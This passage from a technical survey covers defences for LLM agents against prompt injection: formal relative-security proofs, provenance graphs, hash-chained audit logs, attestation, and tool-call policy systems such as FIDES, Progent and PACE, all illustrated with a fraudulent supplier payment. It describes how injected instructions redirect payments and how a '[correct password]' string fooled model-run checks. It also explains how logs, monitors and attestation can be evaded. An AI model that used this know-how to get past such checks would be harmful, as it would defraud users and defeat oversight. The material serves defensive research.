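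PlanTERS also considers only leaks, and a fraudulent payment need not reveal anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to actions such as payments, messages and deletions. An agent has relative integrity if every sequence of trusted inputs and actions that an attacker can cause through it is one the attacker could also cause through the reference agent.

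The paper's example is an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Suppose the invoice includes an instruction to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, and the agent obeys. This violates relative integrity, because the reference agent pays only once whatever the invoice contains. Obeying an instruction to change the payee to Mallory does not violate relative integrity, because the attacker could have put Mallory's name in the payee field and the reference agent would have paid her too.

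The fraud against the purchasing firm is of this second kind. A model that never obeyed a hidden instruction would still have paid the false account number, so the agent passes the test even though the firm loses 4,200 euros. This verdict is reasonable because the model's obedience did not cause the loss, but it shows that the test does not catch losses the plan allows. Dongol recommends adding a check to the plan, such as a list of permitted payees, and proving that the reference agent respects it. Relative integrity then extends this result to every run of the deployed agent whose actions the attacker can change.

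In a banking task from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks and attacks for agents, the agent must pay a bill that contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker as well. One possible fix is to remove the payment tool when the agent reads the bill, which stops the attack but also stops the agent from paying the bill. Another is to allow payments only to the user's known billers. This lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payment to the attacker's account, but it would not stop an injected instruction from making the agent pay a listed biller twice.

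An agent can pass both tests and still be easy to fool, because each test lets the reference agent's attacker choose a different message for each case. In one of the paper's examples, a support desk uses a model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential before releasing the order details. An attacker writes "you have verified me" and the model accepts it. The desk still passes because a real customer who quoted the credential would have received the same reply. But the attacker can use the same email to impersonate any customer, while under the reference agent they would have to guess each customer's credential.

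The desk fails relative robustness, Dongol's stricter test, which requires reference runs that reproduce a leak together with its accompanying actions under a single attacker message. In records from an online game, the text "[correct password]" got past 43 such model-run checks, which Dongol selected because they had failed. Comparing the credential in ordinary code fixes this. The fence theorem does not have this weakness, and the follow-up paper extends it to integrity and robustness.

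### Monitors that refuse everything

A monitor that refuses every tool call passes the test of relative security. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so neither agent can send anything, and they cannot differ in what they leak. The fence on the banking task passes for the same reason, even though it leaves the agent unable to pay bills. Researchers therefore have to measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes, in separate experiments.

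Removing a permission can also turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a plan sends a secret to an outsider, and an injected instruction makes the agent reveal the same secret through a web address. The agent passes because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the monitor then forbids that step of the plan, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the web request becomes a violation even though the agent leaks no more than before. A pass or a failure therefore describes what injection adds under one plan and monitor.

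Fixing the plan in advance need not make an agent less useful. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built a web agent called Baya that writes a complete program before it sees any live page. On 581 website tasks it completed 77.8%, against 66.7% for an agent that had access to website programming interfaces but chose each step as it went. In a separate security test, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the other agent. Baya took nearly four times as long per task, and it is not designed to stop false content from affecting the result. For example, a seller's text could lead it to buy a counterfeit.

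### What the computer has checked

PlanTERS includes verdicts on 25 example agents and about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a long-established proof assistant. Dongol produced the proofs with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Isabelle checked every proof, so errors in them are very unlikely even though an AI helped write them. The remaining risk is that the definitions do not match a real agent.

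*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) explicitly distinguishes proving a theorem from applying it to a deployed system. The proof assistant confirms that the theorem follows from its definitions, but applying it requires further assumptions, such as that the monitor intercepts every operation. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, narrows the gap between proof and deployment by proving some theorems about the checking functions that run in the actual tool. Its other proofs concern simplified models of those functions, and none of the proofs cover tool descriptions, data transport or any hidden effects of a call.

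PlanTERS excludes several kinds of agent and attack:

- agents that choose every step as they go, since they have no fixed plan to give to a reference agent
- systems of several agents
- side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through the size of encrypted messages
- poisoned tools in general, though an appendix models two attacks in which a malicious server hides an instruction in a tool's description
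- tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs
- mistakes by the planner
- actions that do harm without leaking anything, which the follow-up paper covers

Other proofs cover some of the excluded agents. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries an information-flow label. They proved a version of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code during a task. Under this version, a secret can affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else. A useful agent still needs exceptions to this rule, which the programmer has to mark so that a reviewer can find them. Their agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

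Garby and colleagues also show why an informal argument for security may not be enough. CaMeL, an earlier design that tracks the flow of data through a program written by the model, had no such proof. Its tracker ran inside an ordinary loop that retried failed attempts. Whether the policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so an attacker who caused enough retries could extract the secret one bit at a time.

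### How many deployed agents qualify

The PlanTERS theorems apply only to systems that meet seven assumptions.

| Assumption | Requirement | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program carries out the plan | The model skips or changes a step |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The agent has a browser that the monitor does not control |
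| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the model's input only after the monitor allows it | The text arrives before the monitor has decided |
| Silent denials | The attacker sees no effect of a refused request | An error message shows which tool the monitor refused |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session removes everything the model kept from untrusted content | The program loads notes from an earlier session |
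| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan trusts | A calendar accepts invitations from strangers |

The requirement for a fixed plan excludes fewer systems than one might expect. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Sixteen used workflows in which developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

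These figures probably overstate how many agents have a plan in Dongol's sense. One insurance agent always looked up a patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need and identified risks, in that order, but it completed each task autonomously, so the tool calls within the tasks may not have been fixed. The teams also said they put quality ahead of security and relied on general precautions such as read-only access. Pan and colleagues collected the data from April to November 2025, largely through their own networks, and warn against treating them as estimates of how common each practice is.

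Benchmark results are similarly favourable. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis in which a program written in advance could handle each task in WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. For 81% of the tasks, the program needed no model while it ran, and for the other 19% it needed one only to interpret text. No such program can handle a request to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. The analysis assumed that each website had a complete and trustworthy programming interface. Most websites lack one, and the researchers built the interfaces for Baya by hand.

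Complete mediation is hardest for agents that run shell commands. *Tether* (2026) points out that earlier monitors are designed for structured requests with known meanings, whereas the text of a shell command may not show what the command will do. It therefore runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, observes the effects and then applies the policy.

Nobody has yet counted how many deployed agents meet all seven assumptions. The purchasing assistant violates at least three: its model chooses the steps, its notes persist between sessions, and it relies on an account number supplied by a stranger. The firm could replace Friday's loop with a fixed program that reads the invoice, looks up the supplier in a list of confirmed accounts and requests one payment. The model would then only extract the supplier's name and the amount, but the program would still not detect a false amount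 on the invoice.

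## Surveys of how agent runs are recorded

A monitor can apply a rule about where account numbers may come from only if some program has recorded each number's source. For the purchasing assistant, that record would have to cover everything from Monday, when the agent read the suppliers' emails, to the payment on Friday. Engineers can draw on two older standards for such records, one for the history of data and one for monitoring software.

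### The PROV and OpenTelemetry standards

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes the history of data, or of anything else, using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person or an organisation as well as software. In the firm's case, Monday's email is an entity, and saving the note is an activity that used the email and produced another entity, the note. The assistant is an agent acting on behalf of the firm.

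W3C warns that use and generation alone do not show that one thing derives from another. If a painter mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas, the finished painting does not derive from that paint. The standard does not specify how to decide when a derivation exists. This is a serious gap for language models, because a model receives its whole input together and an ordinary log does not show which parts affected the output. If the assistant read forty emails before saving the note, the log would list forty used entities and one generated note, but not which emails affected the note.

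OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how programs report what they are doing. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans, each a timed record of one operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations for agents, including invoking an agent, retrieving documents and executing a tool. The span for invoking an agent must name the operation and the model's provider, and should normally include the name of the model that responded and the number of input and output tokens. The messages, system prompt and tool definitions are recorded only if a developer switches them on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large.

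With the default settings, the firm would know that the assistant ran on Friday, how long it took and which model answered, but it would not have the messages that contained the account number.

These conventions are also still changing. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) noted that the conventions for models and for the Model Context Protocol were still marked "Development", and that the span for retrieval was a recent addition. Newer versions also cover memory operations, according to the vendor TrueFoundry. The firm would need records of those operations to connect Monday's session with Friday's.

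### A graph with nine relations

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers record agent runs and builds on both standards. It represents a run as a graph with two main kinds of node. Artifacts, such as an email, a note or a final answer, have content, while steps, such as a model call or a payment, happen at a certain time. A flat log often puts a tool call and its result in a single entry. The graph separates them, so an investigator can check what the tool did with the call and, separately, whether the result was true.

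Nine relations connect the nodes, in four families that differ in the evidence needed to establish them:

- Procedural relations are Use (a step received an artifact), Generate (a step produced an artifact) and Update (a new version replaced an old one in the same place). The program that runs the agent can usually log these as they happen.
- Causal relations are Trigger (something made a step happen) and Depend-on (something affected how a step was carried out). Testing them generally means running the agent again with the suspected cause removed or changed.
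- The family of content derivation has one member, Derive, which means that one artifact's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's.
- Semantic relations are Support, Contradict and Invalidate. A person or a model has to read the contents of both nodes to judge them, and Invalidate also requires evidence that is later and at least as authoritative.

Use, Generate and Derive mean the same as in PROV. Support and Contradict have no counterpart there, because PROV describes how things were produced and does not compare their content. The graph has no relation for one step following another, because order in time does not show that the earlier step affected the later one.

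Edges also differ in origin. The runtime, the program that runs the agent, emits some edges directly, and Wang and colleagues call these instrumented. A reviewer or an analysis program adds inferred edges afterwards. Declared edges, the weakest kind, are the agent's own statements, such as a citation attached to an answer. A model can cite a passage it did not use, as experiments on citations have tested, or act on a note it never mentions. The reasoning a model writes out before it acts is also its own statement, and may not describe the computation that led to the action.

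### The Friday payment as a graph

The table below sets out the firm's case in this form, with reading the email and saving the note on Monday combined into one step. The last three rows assume that the supplier calls the following week to ask for its money, and a clerk records the call and corrects the note.

| From | Relation | To | How the firm can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's save | Use | Fraudulent email | Runtime log |
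| Monday's save | Generate | Note | Runtime log |
| Fraudulent email | Derive | Note | Comparison of the two texts |
| Friday's model call | Use | Note, invoice | Runtime log |
| Friday's model call | Generate | Payment details | Runtime log |
| Payment call | Use | Payment details | Runtime log |
| Invoice | Trigger | Payment call | Replay without the invoice |
| Payment call | Depend-on | Note | Replay with a different note |
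| Note | Support | Payment call | Human judgement |
| Record of the telephone call | Contradict | Note | Human judgement |
| Record of the telephone call | Invalidate | Note | Human judgement |
| Corrected note | Update | Note | Runtime log, if the memory store keeps versions |

An investigator can use the logged edges to trace the payment back to the note, and the note back to everything the assistant had read by the time it saved the note. If the assistant had read forty emails, the log links the note to all forty. Searching them for the account number would probably identify the fraudulent one, because the model copied the number exactly. The search would be much harder if the model had summarised or paraphrased what it read.

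To find out whether the payment depended on the note, the firm could repeat Friday's session with the supplier's real account number in the note and see whether the payment details changed. It would need a saved copy of everything the model received, access to the same model, and a simulated bank to avoid sending real money. It might also have to repeat the test several times. OpenTelemetry has a field for a request's random seed, but reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. According to Wang and colleagues, this kind of test takes one replay for each suspected dependency.

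Replay cannot show whether the note justified the payment. A note passes the survey's test for Support if its content, assumed true, would be a good reason for the payment. A note that gives a false account number for the supplier therefore passes, and only evidence from elsewhere, such as the telephone call, shows that the number is wrong. A note with a hidden command could trigger a payment but would fail the test if it gave no reason to believe that the firm owed money.

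A monitor has to decide whether to allow a payment before it is sent. At that point it has the logged edges, but there is usually no time for replays or a reviewer. The safe course is to treat every email that the save step used as a possible source of the note, so one email from a stranger makes the note untrusted. More selective rules need either a reliable way to establish Derive or a fixed program that copies the account number from a known field and logs where the number came from.

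Wang and colleagues recommend that developers with a limited budget log each step and spend the rest of the money on replay and trained reviewers, because even a log of every token cannot establish Depend-on or Support. This recommendation follows from their definitions, and they do not use real investigations to compare it with token-level logging. Replay also requires the session's messages, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default.

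The survey defines a smaller graph for readers who only want to know the grounds for an answer. This graph leaves out the procedural and causal edges, and adds "candidate" links wherever content could have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has judged whether the source supports it. In the paper's worked example, a graph with 20 edges keeps 7, loses 13 and gains 4 candidates. The smaller graph can show that a discredited note may have influenced the final answer, but not that a tool call depended on a particular argument, which is what the firm most needs to know about its payment.

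### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A complete record is of limited use to an outsider if the firm can rewrite it. Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. If a trace is only logged, whoever runs the agent could edit it. A tamper-evident trace makes later changes detectable. An attested trace comes with a signed statement vouching for it, and in computer security such statements usually identify the software or hardware that produced the data.

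One way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short, fixed-length value, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different value. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, the log computes

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

so each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it. The owner then signs the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

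*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses a log of this kind in a security system for agents that work across organisations. Each entry records the agent, model, time, tool and a hash of the tool's arguments.

Suppose the firm's log has three entries, for saving the note on Monday, loading it on Friday and making the payment. An employee who helped the fraudster alters Monday's entry to show a different time. An auditor would find the change as follows:

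1. The auditor recomputes the hash of Monday's entry and gets a new value.
2. The entry for loading the note still contains the old value, so the two do not match.
3. If the employee had put the new value into that entry, its own hash would have changed and would no longer match the value in the payment entry. Hiding the change means rewriting every later entry.
4. Each rewritten entry needs a new signature, which the employee cannot produce without the private key.

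In a short test, Nguyen and Husain changed an entry's agent, model, time, tool or argument hash and forged a signature, and their checking program detected each change. It did not detect the removal of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. An employee could therefore delete Friday's payment without breaking the chain while it is still the last entry. Someone who holds the private key can also rewrite the whole log with valid signatures. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to an independent party, who can then detect whether the log has been shortened or changed.

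A hash chain cannot correct an entry that was false when the program wrote it. If the assistant saves the fraudster's number on Monday, the log will show on Friday that the number is unchanged. Evidence that the entry is true has to come from outside the log, ideally before the agent saves anything. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists digital signatures and authorship checks among the ways to verify documents that feed a retrieval system. A valid signature on the email would have shown who sent it, though a fraudster using the supplier's mailbox could pass that check. The chain also cannot reveal an action that the program never logged.

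### Attesting the model, prompt and tools

A log entry can name the wrong model. According to OpenTelemetry, the recorded provider may also be wrong when a request passes through an intermediary. Attestation is meant to give better evidence than a log of what ran.

In ATI, an organisation approves a model, a list of tools and a system prompt for each of its agents. It records these in a signed identity token, storing the prompt as a hash. When the agent sends a request to another organisation, the machine running the agent adds a signed report of the agent's current configuration. The receiving organisation compares the report with the token and refuses the request if they differ. It would therefore refuse a request from an agent with a valid certificate but an edited system prompt.

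Nguyen and Husain tested an earlier, simpler form of these checks in a simulation of eight organisations. They ran each attack up to 75 times, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions. The table gives the share of trials in which the system or the model stopped the attack, before and after they added the attestation checks.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
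| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Changing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection in the data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, since each of those attacks changed something that the program compares with an approved value. They show that the comparison worked in the simulation. The zero for model replacement is more informative. The substitute model performed the task normally, so only a check on the configuration, not the agents' behaviour, could reveal the swap.

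The simulation ran all eight organisations in one process and left out the signed reports, which the researchers released in a separate package that these experiments did not test. The simulated check identified the tool by its module and function name, so it would not detect a change to the function's code if the name stayed the same.

The main weakness of the released version is that the machine running the agent reports on itself. An attacker who controls that machine can make it send the approved values while running something else. Measurements taken and signed by special hardware would be harder to fake, but the prototype does not use such hardware. A firm that rents a model over the internet has a further difficulty because the model runs on the provider's machines.

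Attestation would not have prevented the firm's loss. The assistant had the right model, tools and system prompt on both days. The false number was in a saved note, which the approved configuration does not cover. Prompt injection gets past the checks for the same reason.

### What the survey found missing

Wang and colleagues began with 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new that met their criteria. They ended up with 71 works, of which 51 are peer-reviewed papers, 17 are preprints and 3 are standards or specifications. They chose and rated the works together, without an independent second coder, so there is no measure of how often another reader would agree. They call the review curated rather than exhaustive, and warn that a system may exist even if their tables don't list it. The preprints are concentrated in monitoring and run-time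 enforcement, where they also found some of the largest gaps.

The survey reports that few systems both keep detailed records and serve several uses. Among the 27 entries in its main comparison, citation checkers examine individual claims, but mostly against retrieved documents. Enforcement systems such as CaMeL follow values into tool calls, but often do not check whether the evidence supports what the agent says. A firm that wanted to block a bad payment, explain it to an auditor and repair the damage would probably have to combine several systems. The comparison lists only the main use of each system, so it may understate what some of them can do.

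None of the 25 benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence, through tools and memory, to the final action and any repair. No benchmark earned the top rating on relations, which required publishing correct labels for at least three of the nine relations. Citation benchmarks label Support, benchmarks that trace untrusted data provide evidence of Depend-on, and debugging benchmarks provide evidence of Trigger. None scores whether an agent can repair damage, for example by removing a false note and finding every payment that relied on it. Memory systems rarely keep the history needed for such a repair.

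These ratings are, if anything, generous, because the authors gave each group of benchmarks the score of its best member. Building a better test is difficult because reviewers can reasonably draw different graphs of the same run. They may disagree on whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. There is also no agreed measure of how complete a record is, since the missing parts are unrecorded. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test environment that logs everything, then checking how much of it an ordinary recorder captures. Until someone does this, a firm cannot know how often its provenance records would omit an important step.

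None of the published descriptions used in the main comparison mentions signed, tamper-evident or attested traces, though commercial products may offer more protection. Ordinary logs are enough for a developer looking for a bug, but an auditor or a defrauded supplier would have to trust that the firm had not edited them. ATI shows that a better-protected log is feasible, though so far only in a simulation.

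### Storage and privacy costs

The cryptography adds little time or storage. Nguyen and Husain measured about 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, averaged over 5,000 runs on a laptop. That includes about 24 microseconds to add the log entry, and the total is roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. They did not test the system under heavy load or with thousands of agents. Each entry needs 96 extra bytes, 32 for the hash and 64 for the signature.

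Keeping the messages takes far more storage, partly because an agent's program sends the earlier conversation to the model again at every step. Suppose an agent makes ten model calls and its input grows by 2,000 tokens each time. Recording the full input of every call would store 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 tokens, although only 20,000 of them are distinct. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash avoids the repetition. Greptime says that OpenTelemetry dropped an earlier design that recorded every message as a separate event, because long conversations produced large numbers of events that were hard to search.

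Privacy is harder to handle than storage. Traces can contain passwords, confidential documents and personal data, so a detailed record gives thieves another target. Wang and colleagues recommend recording less, encrypting traces, restricting access and limiting how long firms keep them. But removing material can remove what an auditor needs to check. They also suggest signing only the graph's structure, meaning its nodes, edges and order, so that an auditor could detect deleted or rearranged entries without reading the contents.

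ATI similarly stores only a hash of each tool's arguments. This doesn't reliably hide payment details, because they are often easy to guess. Someone with a list of suppliers' account numbers and recent invoices could hash each combination and look for a match. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would prevent this.

The firm cannot replay a session from a log made only of hashes, so it would also have to keep the original text in a separate, protected store. Unless the law requires it to retain logs, the firm must weigh privacy against evidence when deciding how long to keep the text. If it deletes Monday's email after thirty days, the hash chain remains valid, but nobody can replay Monday's session or read the account number in the email.

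## Experiments on policy checks at tool calls

A record of where an account number came from can prevent a bad payment only if a program checks that record before the money is sent. Researchers have built several such programs and tested them on simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and websites. Some compare labels on the data the agent is using. Others apply written rules to the tool's name and arguments, or trace each argument back through what the agent has read.

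### Labels and joins

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches an information-flow label to every message, tool result and argument. The label's integrity part marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), where untrusted means that an outsider could have written it. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data.

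When the agent combines two pieces of data, the program computes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that respects both. The result is trusted only if both inputs are trusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. Suppose the purchasing assistant combines a supplier's email that Ana and Ben can read with an internal price list that Ben and Carla can read:

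(U, {Ana, Ben}) ⊔ (T, {Ben, Carla}) = (U, {Ben})

Labels ordered this way form a lattice, with trusted, public data at the bottom and untrusted, secret data at the top. Combining data can only move a label upwards.

FIDES cautiously labels a language model's output with the join of the labels on everything in its input. In an ordinary agent, the context starts trusted because it contains only the user's request. One email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted, along with every tool call the model requests afterwards. If the policy allows payments only from a trusted context, the purchasing assistant can't pay anyone for the rest of the session.

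FIDES checks its policies just before each tool call. One policy requires consequential actions to be trusted. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it, which limits what an injected instruction can leak even when the model follows it. Neither policy covers what an outsider might infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because they consider full noninterference too restrictive.

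### Hiding text from the planner

FIDES keeps the context trusted by withholding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. If a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context, the program stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as "#read_emails_0". The planner can pass that name to another tool, for example to forward three emails to a colleague, and the program fills in the contents when the tool runs.

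Summarising the emails is harder because a model has to read them. FIDES uses a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the summary in another variable. An instruction in an email can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but the instruction doesn't reach the planner.

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from the text before it can choose the next step. Suppose a user asks the agent to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed answer type, such as yes or no, and the program prevents the model from producing anything else. If the answer is yes, another query extracts the time and participants into a variable for the calendar tool. A stranger's email can still cause an unwanted calendar entry. But a yes or no gives the planner only one bit, which is too little for an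 instruction, and a choice among eight listed actions gives it at most three bits. FIDES includes the type in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text.

### The Friday payment under a label check

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant on Friday to pay a supplier 4,200 euros, and the planner requests a transfer of that amount to an account number held in a variable. A strict policy allows the transfer only if

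label of call ⊔ label of amount ⊔ label of account number = T

The call and the amount come from the clerk's request, so both are trusted. The outcome depends on the account number.

| Source of the account number | Call | Amount | Account number | Join | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified supplier record | T | T | T | T | Pay |
| Monday's email, through the saved note | T | T | U | U | Block |

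The planner writes the same call in both cases, so only the label on the account number separates them.

This works only if the memory store keeps the label attached to the note from Monday to Friday. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, which would let the fraudulent payment through. The payment would also go through if a clerk pasted the number from the email into the request, because FIDES normally trusts whatever the user types.

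The policy also has to check the call's arguments. FIDES can apply a looser rule that checks only whether the call itself came from a trusted context. Under that rule the money goes to the fraudster, since the planner requested the transfer without having read the email. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues used policies that did not check arguments, so the results concern attacks that take over the planner and provide little evidence about false account numbers.

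### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers most often use to test such systems, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack team. It has 97 user tasks and 36 goals for attackers, who hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

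With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, a basic agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. FIDES without checks did so 21 times, because its planner could still open variables and read their contents. With checks on, neither agent carried out the attacker's goal. The checks alone were therefore enough to stop these attacks. The variables and the quarantined model are useful because they let the agent finish more of its work with the checks on.

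The count of zero involved some judgement. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after reading the runs. They found that the benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool. In other cases across their tests, the policy allowed what the attacker wanted, such as a Slack message without a link, or the attack changed only the wording of an answer. Someone who received the planted message might still consider the attack successful.

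The labels were also unusually well informed, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real firm has to decide which fields outsiders can write to without knowing the attacks in advance.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
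|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both figures compare FIDES with a basic agent whose performance the same policies had greatly reduced. Across the four environments, the basic agent completed an average of about 84% of tasks with checks off, while FIDES completed about 50% with checks on.

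Costa and colleagues also compared the two agents with checks off, to isolate the effect of the extra machinery. The machinery lowered scores by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which confused variable names and often failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Both models are long out of date, and current ones would probably lose less.

A better model cannot recover all of the loss, though. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payments by design. Paying an invoice as written is the same kind of task. The purchasing firm could keep using the agent for it only by endorsing invoices from confirmed suppliers or having a clerk approve each payment.

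### Rules about tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach that doesn't label data. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments. One rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

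A fixed list of permissions doesn't suit an agent that learns its tasks as it works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in Alice's weekly email. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, so the agent then needs to read the mailbox and post on Slack. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the request for that permission arrives in the same way as the legitimate ones.

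Progent has a language model write the initial rules from the user's task and propose changes after each tool result. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they don't, Progent applies them at once. If they do, the change needs approval, and the owner can appoint a person to decide or have all such changes refused automatically. A model misled by the hidden instruction can therefore propose a rule that allows forwarding the inbox, but the rule won't take effect without approval.

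In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved utility on both benchmarks.

They guarantee that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but not that the remaining permissions are the right ones. Suppose the firm's initial rule allows a transfer to any account, because the assistant doesn't know the supplier's number yet. After the assistant loads Monday's note, the model proposes narrowing the rule to the account number in the note, which is the fraudster's. The solver accepts the change because it only removes permissions, and the assistant can then pay only the fraudster. A rule that named the firm's confirmed accounts from the start would have prevented this.

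Villa and colleagues object that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that automatically written rules depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The design they describe used one prompt to decide whether to update the rules and another to update them. The solver reduces the dependence on the model, provided the approver can tell a legitimate expansion from a malicious one.

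### How PACE traces a call

Li and colleagues, whose theorem on reviewing tools before installation appears above, built PACE to decide at the last moment before a tool runs. It combines a graph of what influenced the call with a check on what the call would do:

1. The program freezes the call by copying its arguments, so that nothing can change them between the check and the execution.
2. It adds the call to a graph of what the agent has read and done. If an argument matches an earlier value, an edge connects the two.
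3. It looks for paths from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect of the call, and computes a minimum cut, the cheapest set of edges whose removal breaks every such path.
4. It lists the effects the call would have and tests each against the authority in the user's request. Nothing that the model writes or reads can widen that authority.

The agent can't undo what it has already read, so the program can cut only the edges that belong to the pending call. Li and colleagues show that this leaves a choice between blocking the call and neutralising every argument that suspect data has reached. The cost of the cut is

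min (cost of blocking the call, total cost of neutralising those arguments)

In practice, PACE nearly always has to block the call, because deleting a suspicious argument isn't enough when untrusted text may also have influenced the model's decision to make the call.

For the Friday payment, the path runs from the saved note to the account number to the transfer, so the program would block the payment. But PACE treats anything from a tool, a web page or a memory store as untrusted, so it would also block a transfer to an account number that the assistant had looked up in the firm's verified records, unless something overruled the block. Li and colleagues measured the effect by running a Qwen model with only the path check switched on. On a selection of AgentDojo tasks, no attack succeeded, but utility fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, utility fell from 66.7% to zero.

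The version in the main experiments avoids most of these refusals by letting the effect check overrule the path check. If the path check would block a call but the call's effects fall within the user's authority, the call goes ahead. This version can also allow calls it classes as low-impact even if they fail some checks, and can repair certain calls without rechecking them.

The strongest proofs cover a stricter version that preserves the cut and checks the final call again. Li and colleagues say that they did not test that version, and that the guarantees apply to a step in the tested one only when its action meets their conditions. At the purchasing firm, if the clerk's request authorises a payment to the supplier without specifying the account, the tested version could restore the blocked transfer and pay the fraudster.

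### PACE on eight benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran PACE on eight benchmarks with three models and compared it with a range of published defences. The results fill 79 columns, each for one type of attack on one model. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 columns, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than another defence in 3. In those three, the defence that beat PACE completed fewer tasks, and in one case it completed none. PACE reduced utility by at most 2.9 points compared with no defence.

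The table shows the AgentDojo results, with each system's worst attack type for each model.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PACE | Utility, no defence | Utility, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

These are large reductions for a small loss of utility. Across the 79 columns, the highest remaining attack success rate was 10.5%, for DeepSeek on ASB. Li and colleagues excluded one conditional measure from that count, the second stage of data theft on the InjecAgent benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded with gpt-5.6-luna.

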